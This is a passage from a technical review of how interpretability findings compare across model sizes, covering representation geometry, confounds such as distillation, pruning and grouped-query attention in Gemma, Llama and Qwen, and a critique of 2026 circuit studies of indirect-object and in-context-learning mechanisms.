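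The team also tested whether a model's hidden activations could predict the learning curve of a composite task. For each task, they averaged the activations over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted the curve for a task such as "run" to "RUNNING" from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variance on average, depending on the model. This score is a squared correlation, so it can be high when a predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong level. The predictions also used the curves of other tasks in the same model, so they don't show that a small model's curves predict a large one's.

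### The shape of the hidden states

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked at how many directions a model's hidden states use. They ran many passages through a model, kept the last token's vector from the final layer, and calculated how much of the variation lay along each of the main directions. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variation along direction *i*, the effective rank is

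RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The value is 4 when four directions each hold a quarter of the variation, and close to 1 when one direction holds nearly all of it.

In OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B, and in Pythia, RankMe fell sharply during learning-rate warmup, then rose, and later fell again as variation gathered along the main directions. Li and colleagues call these phases warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. In Pythia models from 1B to 12B, the models' predictions matched short word sequences in the training text most closely late in the entropy-seeking phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA improved mainly during the compression-seeking phase.

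Part of this may reflect the training schedule more than a general law of learning. The first collapse coincides with warmup, which ends after about 3 billion tokens in Pythia, 4 billion in OLMo 2 1B and 8 billion in the 7B. Li and colleagues also saw further expansion and compression late in the 7B run, so the three-phase pattern may be specific to runs of Pythia's length. Comparing RankMe levels between model sizes also needs care, because RankMe can't exceed the hidden size. A second measure, the rate at which variation declines from one direction to the next, doesn't have this limit.

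Even when effective rank is low, the directions with less variation can be important. On SciQ, a set of science questions, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.970 with its vectors intact and 0.966 after the researchers removed the ten directions with the most variation. With only those ten directions left, it scored 0.155. An analysis that keeps only the few directions with the most variation would discard nearly everything the model needs for this task.

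The post-training part of the study uses Tülu 3.1, an 8B model that Ai2 built on Meta's Llama. SFT and DPO expanded the representations, improving results on data like the training examples but making the model less robust on other data. RLVR compressed the representations and reduced the variety of answers. Because the pretraining results come from other families and Tülu 3.1 has only one size, the study doesn't cover a single model from pretraining through post-training or show whether the post-training effects depend on scale. OLMo 2's post-training releases would allow both tests.

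### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Developers also train small models to predict how a large one will turn out. Walsh and colleagues mention a companion project by Bhagia and colleagues (2024) that uses scaling laws for this purpose. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to a series of small runs and extend to a larger one. A common form for the loss of a model with *N* parameters after *D* training tokens is

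*L*(*N*, *D*) = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *L*₀

where *a*, *b*, α, β and *L*₀ come from the fit. The harder part is getting from loss to benchmark scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, loss does not directly track performance on tasks. At the end of pretraining, for example, OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test where guessing gives 25. Its loss was still informative, but its score gave a forecaster almost nothing to work with.

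Ettinger and colleagues faced the same problem when they used small experiments to choose Olmo 3's recipe. They averaged over groups of similar tasks, used substitute measures that work on small models, and either added questions to noisy tests or dropped them. Interpretability researchers have similar options when a small model fails a task.

Some effects do not show up in small or short runs. In Walsh and colleagues' experiments, gradient spikes became more common as models grew, and the same repetitive text could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one. If they had stopped their learning-rate test at 200 billion tokens, they would have picked the wrong learning rate based on training loss. However, they found that the recipe they developed at 1B worked well at 7B, 13B and 32B. A series built for forecasting has to meet a lower standard than a suite for interpretability,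 since two models can follow the same loss curve while using different circuits.

### Other open families

Many other developers have published model families or training checkpoints, with varying value for comparisons between sizes.

| Family | Sizes | Checkpoints from during training | Training text public | Trap for size comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 125M to 175B | Mainly final weights | No | Nobody outside Meta can check what each size learned from |
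| BLOOM (BigScience) | 560M to 176B | At some sizes | Partly | The developers rewound one run and skipped some text |
| Cerebras-GPT (Cerebras) | 111M to 13B | Final weights only | Yes, the Pile | Larger models trained on more text |
| LLM360 | 7B (Amber, Crystal), 70B (K2-V2) | Yes | Yes | Amber and Crystal differ in data, not size |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 3B | Yes | Yes | There is only one size |
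| Marin (Stanford) | 8B, 32B | Yes | Yes | Two sizes can't establish a trend |
| Apertus (Swiss AI) | 8B, 70B | Yes | Yes | Two sizes, nearly ninefold apart |

Cerebras-GPT complements Pythia because each of its models was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while all Pythia models were trained on the same text. If a circuit grows with model size in both families, neither the total amount of text nor the amount per parameter is a likely cause. Both families were trained on the Pile, so comparing them can't rule out the training data as a cause.

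Amber and Crystal are useful as a control because they are the same size, but Crystal's training text leans towards code and Amber's towards natural language. The difference between them gives a rough idea of how much same-sized models can differ for reasons other than scale. If a 7B and a 32B model from another family differ by no more than that, the difference is weak evidence for an effect of size.

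## Gemma, Llama and Qwen: what changes between sizes of a commercial open family

Google, Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of models far more capable than Pythia, but not the training text or a series of checkpoints from pretraining. Researchers comparing two sizes of Gemma, Llama or Qwen therefore rely mostly on technical reports, model cards and configuration files. These show that models in the same family can differ in how they were made as well as in size. Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model conventionally on text, but trained the two smaller ones to imitate a larger model. Meta made its smallest Llama 3.2 models by pruning a larger one.

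A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible output tokens. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many alternative MLPs in each layer and sends each token through only a few. In the name Qwen3-235B-A22B, 235 billion is the total parameter count and 22 billion is the number active on any one token. The table lists heads as query heads / key-value sets. Tokens per parameter are calculated from exact parameter counts for Gemma 2 and 3 and from nominal sizes for the rest.

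| Model | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter (approx.) | Imitated a larger model in pretraining? | What else changes with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 770 | Yes | 26 layers, 8/4 heads |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 870 | Yes | 42 layers, 16/8 heads |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 | 480 | No | 46 layers, 32/16 heads, smaller heads |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 | 2,000 | Yes | Text only, 32K context |
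| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 1,030 | Yes | Text and images, 128K context |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 1,020 | Yes | Text and images, 128K context |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 | 520 | Yes | Text and images, 128K context |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Extra embeddings in every layer; audio input |
| Gemma 4 12B | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No separate image or audio encoder |
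| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | MoE; no audio |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Dense; no audio |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | About 15 | 1,900 and 210 | No | Dense |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | Up to 9 | Not comparable | Yes | Pruned before distillation |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | About 18 | 36,000 to 6,000 | None reported | Tied, 2 key-value sets |
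| Qwen2.5 7B | About 18 | 2,600 | None reported | Untied, 4 key-value sets |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 32B, 72B | About 18 | 1,300 to 250 | None reported | Untied, 8 key-value sets |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 60,000 | None reported | 28 layers, 16/8 heads, tied |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36 | 21,000 | None reported | 28 layers, 16/8 heads, tied |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 9,000 | None reported | 36 layers, 32/8 heads, tied |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 4,500 | None reported | 36 layers, 32/8 heads, untied |
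| Qwen3 14B | 36 | 2,600 | None reported | 40 layers, 40/8 heads, untied |
| Qwen3 32B | 36 | 1,100 | None reported | 64 layers, 64/8 heads, untied |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 36 | 1,200 | None reported | MoE, 48 layers, 32/4 heads, untied |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 36 | 150 | None reported | MoE, 94 layers, 64/4 heads, untied |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B to 27B (five sizes) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Dense |
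| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B, 397B-A17B | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | MoE |

Qwen3 comes closest to a controlled suite. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all eight sizes trained on the same 36-trillion-token dataset, but the dataset is not public, and the Qwen team chose a separate learning rate and batch size for each model. The number of training tokens per parameter also varies about 50-fold among the dense sizes. The 32B model has the lowest ratio of these, and it still had over 20 times as many tokens per parameter as Pythia-12B.

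### Models trained to imitate a larger one

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities for every candidate token, not just from the token that came next. As *Gemma 2* (2024) sets it out, the student minimizes

−Σₓ P_teacher(*x* | context) · log P_student(*x* | context)

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens *x*. After "John gave a drink to", the ordinary target is "Mary" alone. A teacher might put 80 per cent on "Mary", 5 per cent on "her" and 3 per cent on "the", and the student learns those alternatives as well.

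Google's Gemma team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens with and without distillation from a 7B teacher. The model's average score on three benchmarks was 67.7 with the teacher and 60.3 without. At 400 million parameters, distillation lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19 to 17, which matched a 1B model trained without a teacher. In that test, distillation lowered perplexity as much as making the model two and a half times larger, so a comparison between models that ignores distillation could badly misjudge the effect of size.

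In Gemma 2, the 2B and 9B models were distilled from a teacher and the 27B was not. If the two smaller models used similar circuits for indirect objects and the 27B used a different one, a researcher might report a threshold somewhere above 9 billion parameters, but distillation could also explain the pattern. The *Gemma 2* report describes its aim as distilling "from 27B to 9B", so the 9B model's teacher was probably the 27B or a model of similar size. Agreement between the 9B and 27B would then be weak evidence that both learned the same solution independently.

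Gemma 3 removes the mismatch by using distillation at all four sizes, but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does not name the teacher. If all four models had the same teacher, a mechanism they share could come from that teacher. The teacher's influence may also vary with training length, which ranged from 2 to 14 trillion tokens across the released models. When the Gemma team trained the same student with a small teacher and with a large one, the small teacher worked better in short runs and the large one in long runs.

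Distillation on output probabilities trains the student to reproduce the teacher's behavior, including its mistakes. Developing similar internal representations may be an easy way to do that, but the student does not have to use the same attention heads as its teacher. It is unclear how much of the teacher's internal organization carries over.

Imitation is also common in post-training, even where pretraining was ordinary. Gemma 2 was fine-tuned on answers written mostly by a larger model. The Qwen3 team distilled its smaller models using both answers the teacher wrote and answers the student produced itself, and reports that this beat reinforcement learning on performance and efficiency. A researcher who found the same backtracking mechanism in a small and a large Qwen3 model therefore could not conclude that reinforcement learning had produced it separately in each.

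Influence can pass between generations too. Qwen2.5 models wrote trillions of tokens of Qwen3's training data, so Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are not independent families.

### Models cut down from a larger one

Pruning removes parts of a trained network and keeps the rest, weights included. A NVIDIA blog post describes one procedure:

1. Start with a 15B model and estimate the importance of each layer, neuron, attention head and hidden dimension.
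2. Remove the least important parts until 8B parameters remain.
3. Retrain the 8B model briefly, with the original as its teacher.
4. Prune and distil the 8B model again to make a 4B one.

Meta did something similar with Llama 3.2. According to its model card, as reproduced by NVIDIA, the 1B and 3B models learned from the output scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Meta used distillation after pruning "to recover performance". Meta's launch announcement identified the pruned model as Llama 3.1 8B. Meta may not have ranked components as NVIDIA did.

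If a name-mover head in the 8B model survived pruning, the 1B model would have one because Meta kept it, so finding the head in both models would not be two independent discoveries. Pruning could also create a difference that looks like an effect of size. If it removed backup heads because they seemed unimportant, the small model's circuit would look simpler than the large one's, and a researcher might credit that to size.

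A pruned model also inherits part of its training history from a larger one. The 1B and 3B models trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, but they started from weights already trained as part of the 8B model. Tokens per parameter therefore mean little for such models. It also makes little sense to ask when a mechanism formed in the 1B model, because it may have formed in the 8B.

### Heads, keys and values

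An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies a value from the tokens that match best. Heads that share keys and values under grouped-query attention can attend to different tokens, but they copy from the same set of values.

In Gemma 2, two query heads share each key-value set at every size. In the dense Qwen3 models, the number of sets stays at 8 while the number of query heads increases from 16 at 0.6B to 64 at 32B, so the number of heads per set rises from two to eight. If this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer components, as Venkatesh suspects, Qwen3 circuits would become more concentrated with scale even if size itself had no effect. Replacing one value vector also affects two heads in the 0.6B model and eight in the 32B model, so the intervention is larger in the larger model.

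Gemma 2 27B also has smaller attention heads than the 2B and 9B models, with 128 dimensions instead of 256, and wider MLPs, at 16 times the hidden state's width instead of 8. Removing one head from the 27B therefore takes away less, and a finding that MLPs do more of the computation at 27B could simply reflect their extra width.

Attention scaling changes as well. A head computes each score as

score = (query · key) / √*c*

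and *c* is normally the head size. The 2B and 9B models follow this rule with *c* = 256, but the 27B uses its hidden size divided by its number of heads, 4,608 / 32 = 144. A tool that assumed 128 would make every attention score in the 27B about 6 per cent too large. The attention patterns would look slightly too sharp, and only at that size.

### One vocabulary table or two

Qwen3 switches from tied to untied embeddings between 4B and 8B. Tying saves proportionally more memory in small models, because the vocabulary table is a larger share of their parameters. In Gemma 3, it takes up 30 per cent of the 1B model's parameters and only 5 per cent of the 27B's. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists LG's EXAONE 3.5 as following the same pattern, with tied embeddings at 2.4B and untied at 7.8B.

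Tying affects any analysis that uses the readout. In a tied model, the vector that represents the input "Mary" also raises the score of the output "Mary". A head that copies this vector unchanged will pass a test for name movers that relies on the embedding and unembedding tables, such as the weight-based score of Tigges and colleagues. In an untied model, a head that copies names has to translate between the two tables. If heads pass the test in Qwen3-4B and fail in Qwen3-8B, the cause could be the extra table, because the two models have the same number of layers and heads. Gemma 2 avoids the problem by tying embeddings at every size.

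Tying also affects how fast the readout learns. In a tied model, giving the readout its own learning rate, as He and colleagues did, would change the input embeddings too.

### Layers of different kinds

In the newest families, some sizes contain parts that others lack. Google says Gemma 4, released in 2026, spans four architectures. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and Google DeepMind's model card list differences that could make comparisons between sizes misleading.

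- **Per-layer embeddings.** In E2B and E4B, every layer has its own small embedding for each token. These tables hold nearly half of E2B's 5.1 billion parameters. A probe could easily recover the current word in the last layers of E2B and fail in the 31B, because the small model adds the word's identity again at every layer.

- **Reused keys and values.** E2B reuses stored keys and values in 20 of its 35 layers, and E4B in 18 of its 42. Changing the vector at "Mary" just before such a layer does not change what the layer's heads read from "Mary". The patch would seem to show that the small model had already moved the name elsewhere.

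- **Keys that double as values.** In the 12B, 26B and 31B models, the layers that attend to the whole text use one vector as both key and value. Patching it changes both where a head looks and what it copies, which researchers often want to separate.

- **Attention windows.** Most layers can attend only to recent tokens: the last 512 in E2B and E4B, and the last 1,024 in the larger models. If a name recurs 700 tokens later, most layers in the small models can't reach its first occurrence. A test at that distance could wrongly suggest that a type of head appears only with scale.

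- **Images and audio.** Google pretrained E2B, E4B and 12B on audio, but not the two largest models. A latent for speech sounds in E4B and not in the 31B would reflect the training data. Gemma 3 has the same issue with images, which the 1B model cannot process.

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total parameters or the smaller number it uses for each token. Gemma 4's 26B-A4B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses 3.8 billion per token, fewer than E4B's 4.5 billion. On MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, it scores 82.6 per cent, above both E4B (69.4) and the dense 12B (77.2). It is the smallest of the three by active parameters and the largest by total parameters, so its place in a scaling trend depends on which count a researcher uses. The same is true of models in Llama 4, the newest generation under the Llama name. The Qwen3 report lists Llama 4 Scout and Maverick at 17 billion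 active parameters each, but at 109 and 402 billion in total.

Patching is also harder to interpret in Qwen3's MoE models, which send each token to 8 of 128 experts. The original and corrupted versions of the John and Mary sentence could activate different experts, so a change in the output may come from different information or from different weights. A dense Qwen3 model uses the same weights for both versions, so the MoE model's circuit could look more specialized just because of routing.

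Qwen3.5, also from 2026, changes the attention layers. According to Qwen's model cards, the 9B and 27B models both repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one ordinary attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Only 8 of the 9B model's 32 layers, and 16 of the 27B model's 64, therefore produce the attention patterns that researchers use to find name movers.

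The 9B card also lists "sparse Mixture-of-Experts" among the highlights of Qwen3.5, but the highlights evidently describe the whole family. Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.5 Brings Native Multimodality and Long Context to Small Open Models* lists the 9B as dense, and the card's layer layout shows ordinary MLPs. Qwen3.8, a newer generation, is already appearing, and its sizes will need the same checks.

### Auditing a pair of models

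Before comparing two sizes, a researcher can do the following.

1. **Trace the lineage.** Record whether each model started from random weights or from a pruned parent, which teacher it had, and how many tokens it trained on. Treat an undisclosed teacher as a possible shared one. NVIDIA's catalogue page for NVIDIA's *Llama 3.2 1B* lists even the method of data collection as undisclosed, so some entries will stay blank.

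2. **Read both configuration files.** The fields `hidden_size`, `num_hidden_layers`, `num_attention_heads`, `num_key_value_heads` and `head_dim` give the basic shape. `tie_word_embeddings` records tying, and in Gemma files `query_pre_attn_scalar` holds the attention-scaling constant. `layer_types` shows whether a layer uses full, sliding-window or linear attention. In Qwen3.5 models, `full_attention_interval` gives the spacing of the full-attention layers, as Modular's *pipelines.architectures.qwen3 5* documents. The vocabulary size and any expert count belong on the list too.

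3. **Look for inherited weights.** A pruned model usually keeps its parent's vocabulary, so the two embedding tables have matching rows. Each column holds one hidden dimension's values across the vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3. Correlate every column of the small model with every column of the large one. Two unrelated models have no reason to use the same dimension for the same purpose, and for random numbers the best of 4,096 correlations would be only about 0.01. Real tables have more structure, so a third model with the same tokenizer makes a better baseline. If many columns match far more closely than the baseline, the small model probably inherited them, and the matched columns also allow a comparison of individual heads.

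4. **Look for aligned layers.** Run both models on the same text and compare their activations with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

   CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

*X* and *Y* have one row per token, with each column's mean subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The hidden sizes can differ. A pruned model that lost whole layers should match its parent along a sharp line that skips the missing layers. Independent models tend to match more loosely, at similar relative depths.

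5. **Compare mistakes.** A distilled student need not share any weights with its teacher, so step 3 can't detect it. Agreement on wrong answers gives a hint. A student that agreed with its suspected teacher much more than comparable independent models did would be suspect.

A positive result in step 3 is strong evidence of inheritance, but a negative one doesn't rule it out. The developer might have mixed hidden dimensions during pruning, or the retraining might have weakened the match. Steps 4 and 5 provide weaker evidence, because training on similar text also makes models alike.

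### Comparisons that hold up

Some pairs are fairly well matched. Qwen3's 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same depth, heads, weight tying and training budget, so they differ mainly in layer width, though their learning rates and batch sizes also differ. Gemma 2's 2B and 9B were both trained with a teacher model, use heads of the same size and saw similar numbers of training tokens per parameter. Gemma 3's 4B and 12B are similarly matched, at about 1,000 tokens per parameter each. For Llama, comparing 8B with 70B is safer than any comparison involving the 1B or 3B. Qwen3.5's 9B and 27B at least share a layer pattern.

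Comparing a base model with its post-trained version at one size avoids most of these problems, since both have the same architecture and pretraining. Comparing families helps test claims of universality if the families don't share a teacher or synthetic data. A shared origin weakens only the claim that models found a mechanism independently. If a researcher shows by ablation that Llama 3.2 1B uses a name-mover head, the finding is true of that model wherever the head came from.

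Researchers use these families despite the confounds because the models can do more. With 25 worked examples, Gemma 2 2B answers 55.7 per cent of the harder ARC science questions correctly, far more than Pythia-12B answered without examples. Even E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, solves 37.5 per cent of the problems in AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and the 31B solves 89.2 per cent. Researchers can therefore study reasoning at every size, along with refusals and other products of post-training. Published sparse dictionaries also exist for several of the families, so researchers don't have to train their own.

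These are also the models that people run. Google DeepMind designed the smallest Gemma 4 models for phones and the larger ones for laptops and workstations. If a mechanism makes one of these models unreliable or easy to misuse, it matters to the model's users even if it came from pruning or distillation.

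## Circuits compared across the sizes of Qwen, Llama and Pythia

Three studies from 2026 compared mechanisms across the sizes of commercial model families, despite the confounds. The strength of their evidence varies widely, mostly because of how the researchers searched each model.

### Grouped-query attention as a rival to size

Venkatesh compared Pythia at 160M, 1.4B and 6.9B with Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B, and argues that attention design predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than parameter count does. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which head *i* computes

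output of head *i* = softmax(*Q*ᵢ*K*₉ᵀ / √*d*) *V*₉, where the shared set *g* = ⌊*i* / *r*⌋

Here the subscript on *K* and *V* is the set number *g*, *d* is the head size, and *r* is the number of heads that share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads and two sets per layer, so heads 0 to 5 use set 0 and heads 6 to 11 use set 1. Zeroing the values in set 1 removes the output of six heads, while in Pythia it removes the output of only one.

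To measure concentration on the indirect-object task, Venkatesh did the following:

1. Remove each head in turn on 20 sentences and record how far the logit difference falls.
2. Rank the heads by that fall.
3. Remove them cumulatively, starting from the top, on up to 500 sentences.
4. Count the removals needed to destroy 80 per cent of the model's performance.

He ran similar counts on induction, using random repeated tokens, and on factual recall, using questions with one-token answers. For factual recall, he tested each model on the facts it could recall and on the facts that all three models in its family could recall.

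| Model | Heads / key-value sets per layer | Logit difference, indirect objects | Removals, indirect objects | Removals, induction | Removals, facts the model knows | Removals, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 / 12 | 0.29 | 5 | Over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 / 16 | 0.41 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 / 32 | 0.55 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 / 2 | 0.39 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
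| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 / 2 | 1.37 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 / 4 | 0.79 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the families is large, but the counts may not be in the same units. Venkatesh attributes the gap to the fact that removing one key-value set disrupts every head that uses it. If each Qwen removal does that, the single removal on the indirect-object task disrupts six or seven heads, compared with two to five in Pythia. The six removals for induction disrupt up to 36 heads at 1.5B and 42 at 7B, compared with 22 and 28 in the Pythia models of similar size. Counted this way, Qwen's circuits are no more concentrated than Pythia's on either task. Sharing makes removing each part more disruptive by design, but that doesn't show that the model computes the answer in fewer places.

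Factual recall still favours Qwen on this count, but the evidence there has other problems. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the critical part is in layer 0 for both facts and indirect objects. A layer-0 head has access only to the tokens themselves. It could detect that "John" occurs twice, but it is hard to see why recalling the capital of France would need the same layer, unless later layers depend on it for everything, in which case removing that part would damage any task. Venkatesh's controls were a random middle-layer head for indirect objects and other layers for facts, which don't test this possibility. A better control would remove the other key-value sets in layer 0 and measure the loss on ordinary text. Replacing the values with their average would also be less noisy than zeroing them.

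After the top removal, Qwen2.5-1.5B's logit difference fell from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model preferred the wrong name. If the model had only lost track of the right name, the difference should have ended near zero, so the size of the drop also suggests that something else is involved.

Several of the numbers are also hard to interpret:

- Venkatesh writes that Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight removals on factual recall, but his table gives one. He describes a sudden transition between 0.5B and 1.5B. If the table is right, the count doesn't change there, and only the critical layer moves, from 4 to 0.
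- He credits a 97.2 per cent fall in accuracy at 1.5B to one key-value set in his text, and to removing all the heads in layer 0 in his table.
- Pythia-160M has 144 heads. If 135 have to go before its accuracy on facts collapses, the count probably shows that the method found no circuit at all.
- Pythia-6.9B needs four removals on one set of facts and 93 on another, so the choice of facts matters more than the size of the model. Pythia-160M limits the shared set to 84 easy facts.
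- On induction, Pythia-160M did 7.7 nats worse than random guessing, so its count says nothing about an induction circuit.
- The logit differences on the indirect-object task are tiny. Pythia-160M's 0.29 means odds of about 1.3 to 1 for the right name, and the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reaches only about 4 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 35 to 1 on its own set of sentences.

Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect. He also prompted the families differently. For factual recall, he gave Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer. His results are more useful within Qwen2.5, where the indirect-object count stays at one across a 14-fold range of sizes. Overall, the results are a good reason to record the attention design of every model in a size comparison, but they are weak evidence that grouped-query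 attention makes large models easier to interpret.

### The same search at four sizes of Qwen3

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, kept to one family for their size comparison. They studied prompts that show a model several labelled sentences and ask it to label one more. The labels can be arbitrary, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints, so the model has to get the meaning of each label from the prompt. They first worked out the mechanism in the base version of Qwen3-4B:

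1. About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the label token after it.
2. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads look for label tokens whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels.
3. A "gate" lets the readers work only when some label has occurred more than once.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

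The gate works through the arithmetic of attention. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a reader with nothing to read still has to attend somewhere, and these heads attend to the first token of the prompt. If *n* of the *N* labels match, the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels is

share = *n*e^*L* / (*n*e^*L* + (*N* − *n*) + *c* + e^*S*)

*L* is the attention score of a matching label and *S* is that of the first token, both relative to the score of a label that doesn't match. The term *c* covers the rest of the prompt. Suppose two of four labels match, with *L* = 2, *S* = 3 and *c* = 0. The reader gives 40 per cent of its attention to the matching labels and 54 per cent to the first token. In one strong reader, the gate lowered the first token's score by 1.75 relative to that of the matching labels. The same change would raise the matching labels' share in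 the example to 73 per cent.

Gao and Gao searched Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B without carrying over any head numbers or the gate direction. At each size, they replaced the output of each upper-layer head, one at a time, with its average and measured the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other. They called a head a reader if replacing its output reliably lowered the margin, and a brake if doing so reliably raised it. They used 384 prompts per model, with four kinds of label: symbols, rare words, words that fit the classes ("animal" and "food"), and the same words swapped.

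| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads searched | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Margin, fitting words (nats) | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, swapped words | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Summed effect of removing readers | −2.1 | −2.6 | −4.7 | −5.9 |
| Largest reader, share of margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Summed effect of removing brakes | +0.8 | +1.2 | +3.8 | +3.3 |
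| Effect of switching on the gate | +1.75 | +0.95 | +0.25 | +1.11 |

The search found readers, brakes and a working gate at every size, which is good evidence that the same types of head produce the behaviour from 0.6B to 8B. The growth in the readers' effect is harder to interpret because the margin also grows with size. If the effects are averages over all four kinds of label, as the design suggests, the readers' summed effect is 2.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0 times the average margin at the four sizes, so the readers do not become stronger relative to the margin.

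The readers' effect grows by about a quarter between models that share a layout (0.6B to 1.7B, and 4B to 8B), but by 80 per cent between 1.7B and 4B, where the number of heads per layer doubles. The sums add the effects of removing heads one at a time, and those effects can overlap, so a sum does not measure the effect of removing all the readers at once. With 288 heads and 95 per cent intervals, chance alone would produce about seven apparent brakes, so the 13 found at each of the two smallest sizes are weak evidence about how many brakes those models have.

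### Predictions that missed

Gao and Gao wrote down predictions before they ran the size comparison. They expected the summed effect of the brakes to rise with every step in size, but it peaked at 4B and fell at 8B. They also expected the gate to have a clear effect at every size, but at 4B the interval for its effect included zero. They predicted that doubling the strength of the gate signal would help at every size, but it made no difference at 8B. They also made two smaller errors in predicting margins at 1.7B and 0.6B.

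The predictions that held, such as the rise in the readers' effect, are more credible because the paper also reports these misses. But the original wording of the predictions can't be checked, because the appendix the paper cites for them contains a table of results instead.

The swapped-word results address an older finding. Wei and colleagues had reported in 2023 that only large models follow swapped labels, while small ones answer by what the words mean. Gao and Gao split the margin into two parts:

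part that follows the examples = (margin with fitting words + margin with swapped words) / 2

part that follows word meaning = (margin with fitting words − margin with swapped words) / 2

At 0.6B the two parts are 1.07 and 1.10 nats, so they nearly cancel when the words are swapped. At 8B they are 3.90 and 2.85 nats, and the examples have the larger effect. An ability can therefore seem to appear with scale when two existing tendencies grow at different rates.

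Gao and Gao attribute part of the shift to brakes on word meaning, whose summed effect rises from 1.7 to 4.0 nats as the swapped-word margin rises. With only four model sizes, almost any quantity that grows with size would fit as well, including the readers' effect. A more direct test would be to weaken those brakes in the 8B model until it behaved like the 0.6B model.

Most surprisingly, the 4B and 8B models have the same five strongest readers and the same five strongest brakes, down to the head number. The 0.6B and 1.7B models share their two strongest brakes and nine reader positions. Gao and Gao can't tell whether the cause is initialization, data order or the task. The task alone is an unlikely cause, because heads within a layer are interchangeable and nothing in the task favours head 11 over head 12. The matching head numbers suggest that the models in each pair had related starting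 weights. If so, the circuit did not arise independently in each of the four models.

### The same circuit in SmolLM3 and Llama

Gao and Gao also looked for the mechanism in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They counted it as replicated only if the same intervention had an effect in the same direction, with an interval that excluded zero, and a matched control had almost no effect. The size of the effect could differ.

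In one test, a prompt was changed so that the right answer flipped, and only the outputs of 20 readers were copied from the changed prompt into the original run. This reproduced about 60 per cent of the flip in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. Llama's gate was much weaker. When no label repeated, Llama still answered with a label 67 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen. SmolLM3 is the better check on Qwen because Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning and distilling a larger model.

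All three models use grouped-query attention, so their results bear on Venkatesh's claim that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into one or two heads. In Qwen3-4B, removing any single head's output at the end of the prompt changed a 1.3-nat margin by at most 0.14 nats. Gao and Gao found that no head wrote more than 0.2 nats directly into the answer, so at least seven heads had to contribute. But when they copied shared values instead of head outputs, three of 72 key-value sets carried about half of the effect of swapping the labels, so the circuit looks more concentrated when measured by key-value set than by head.

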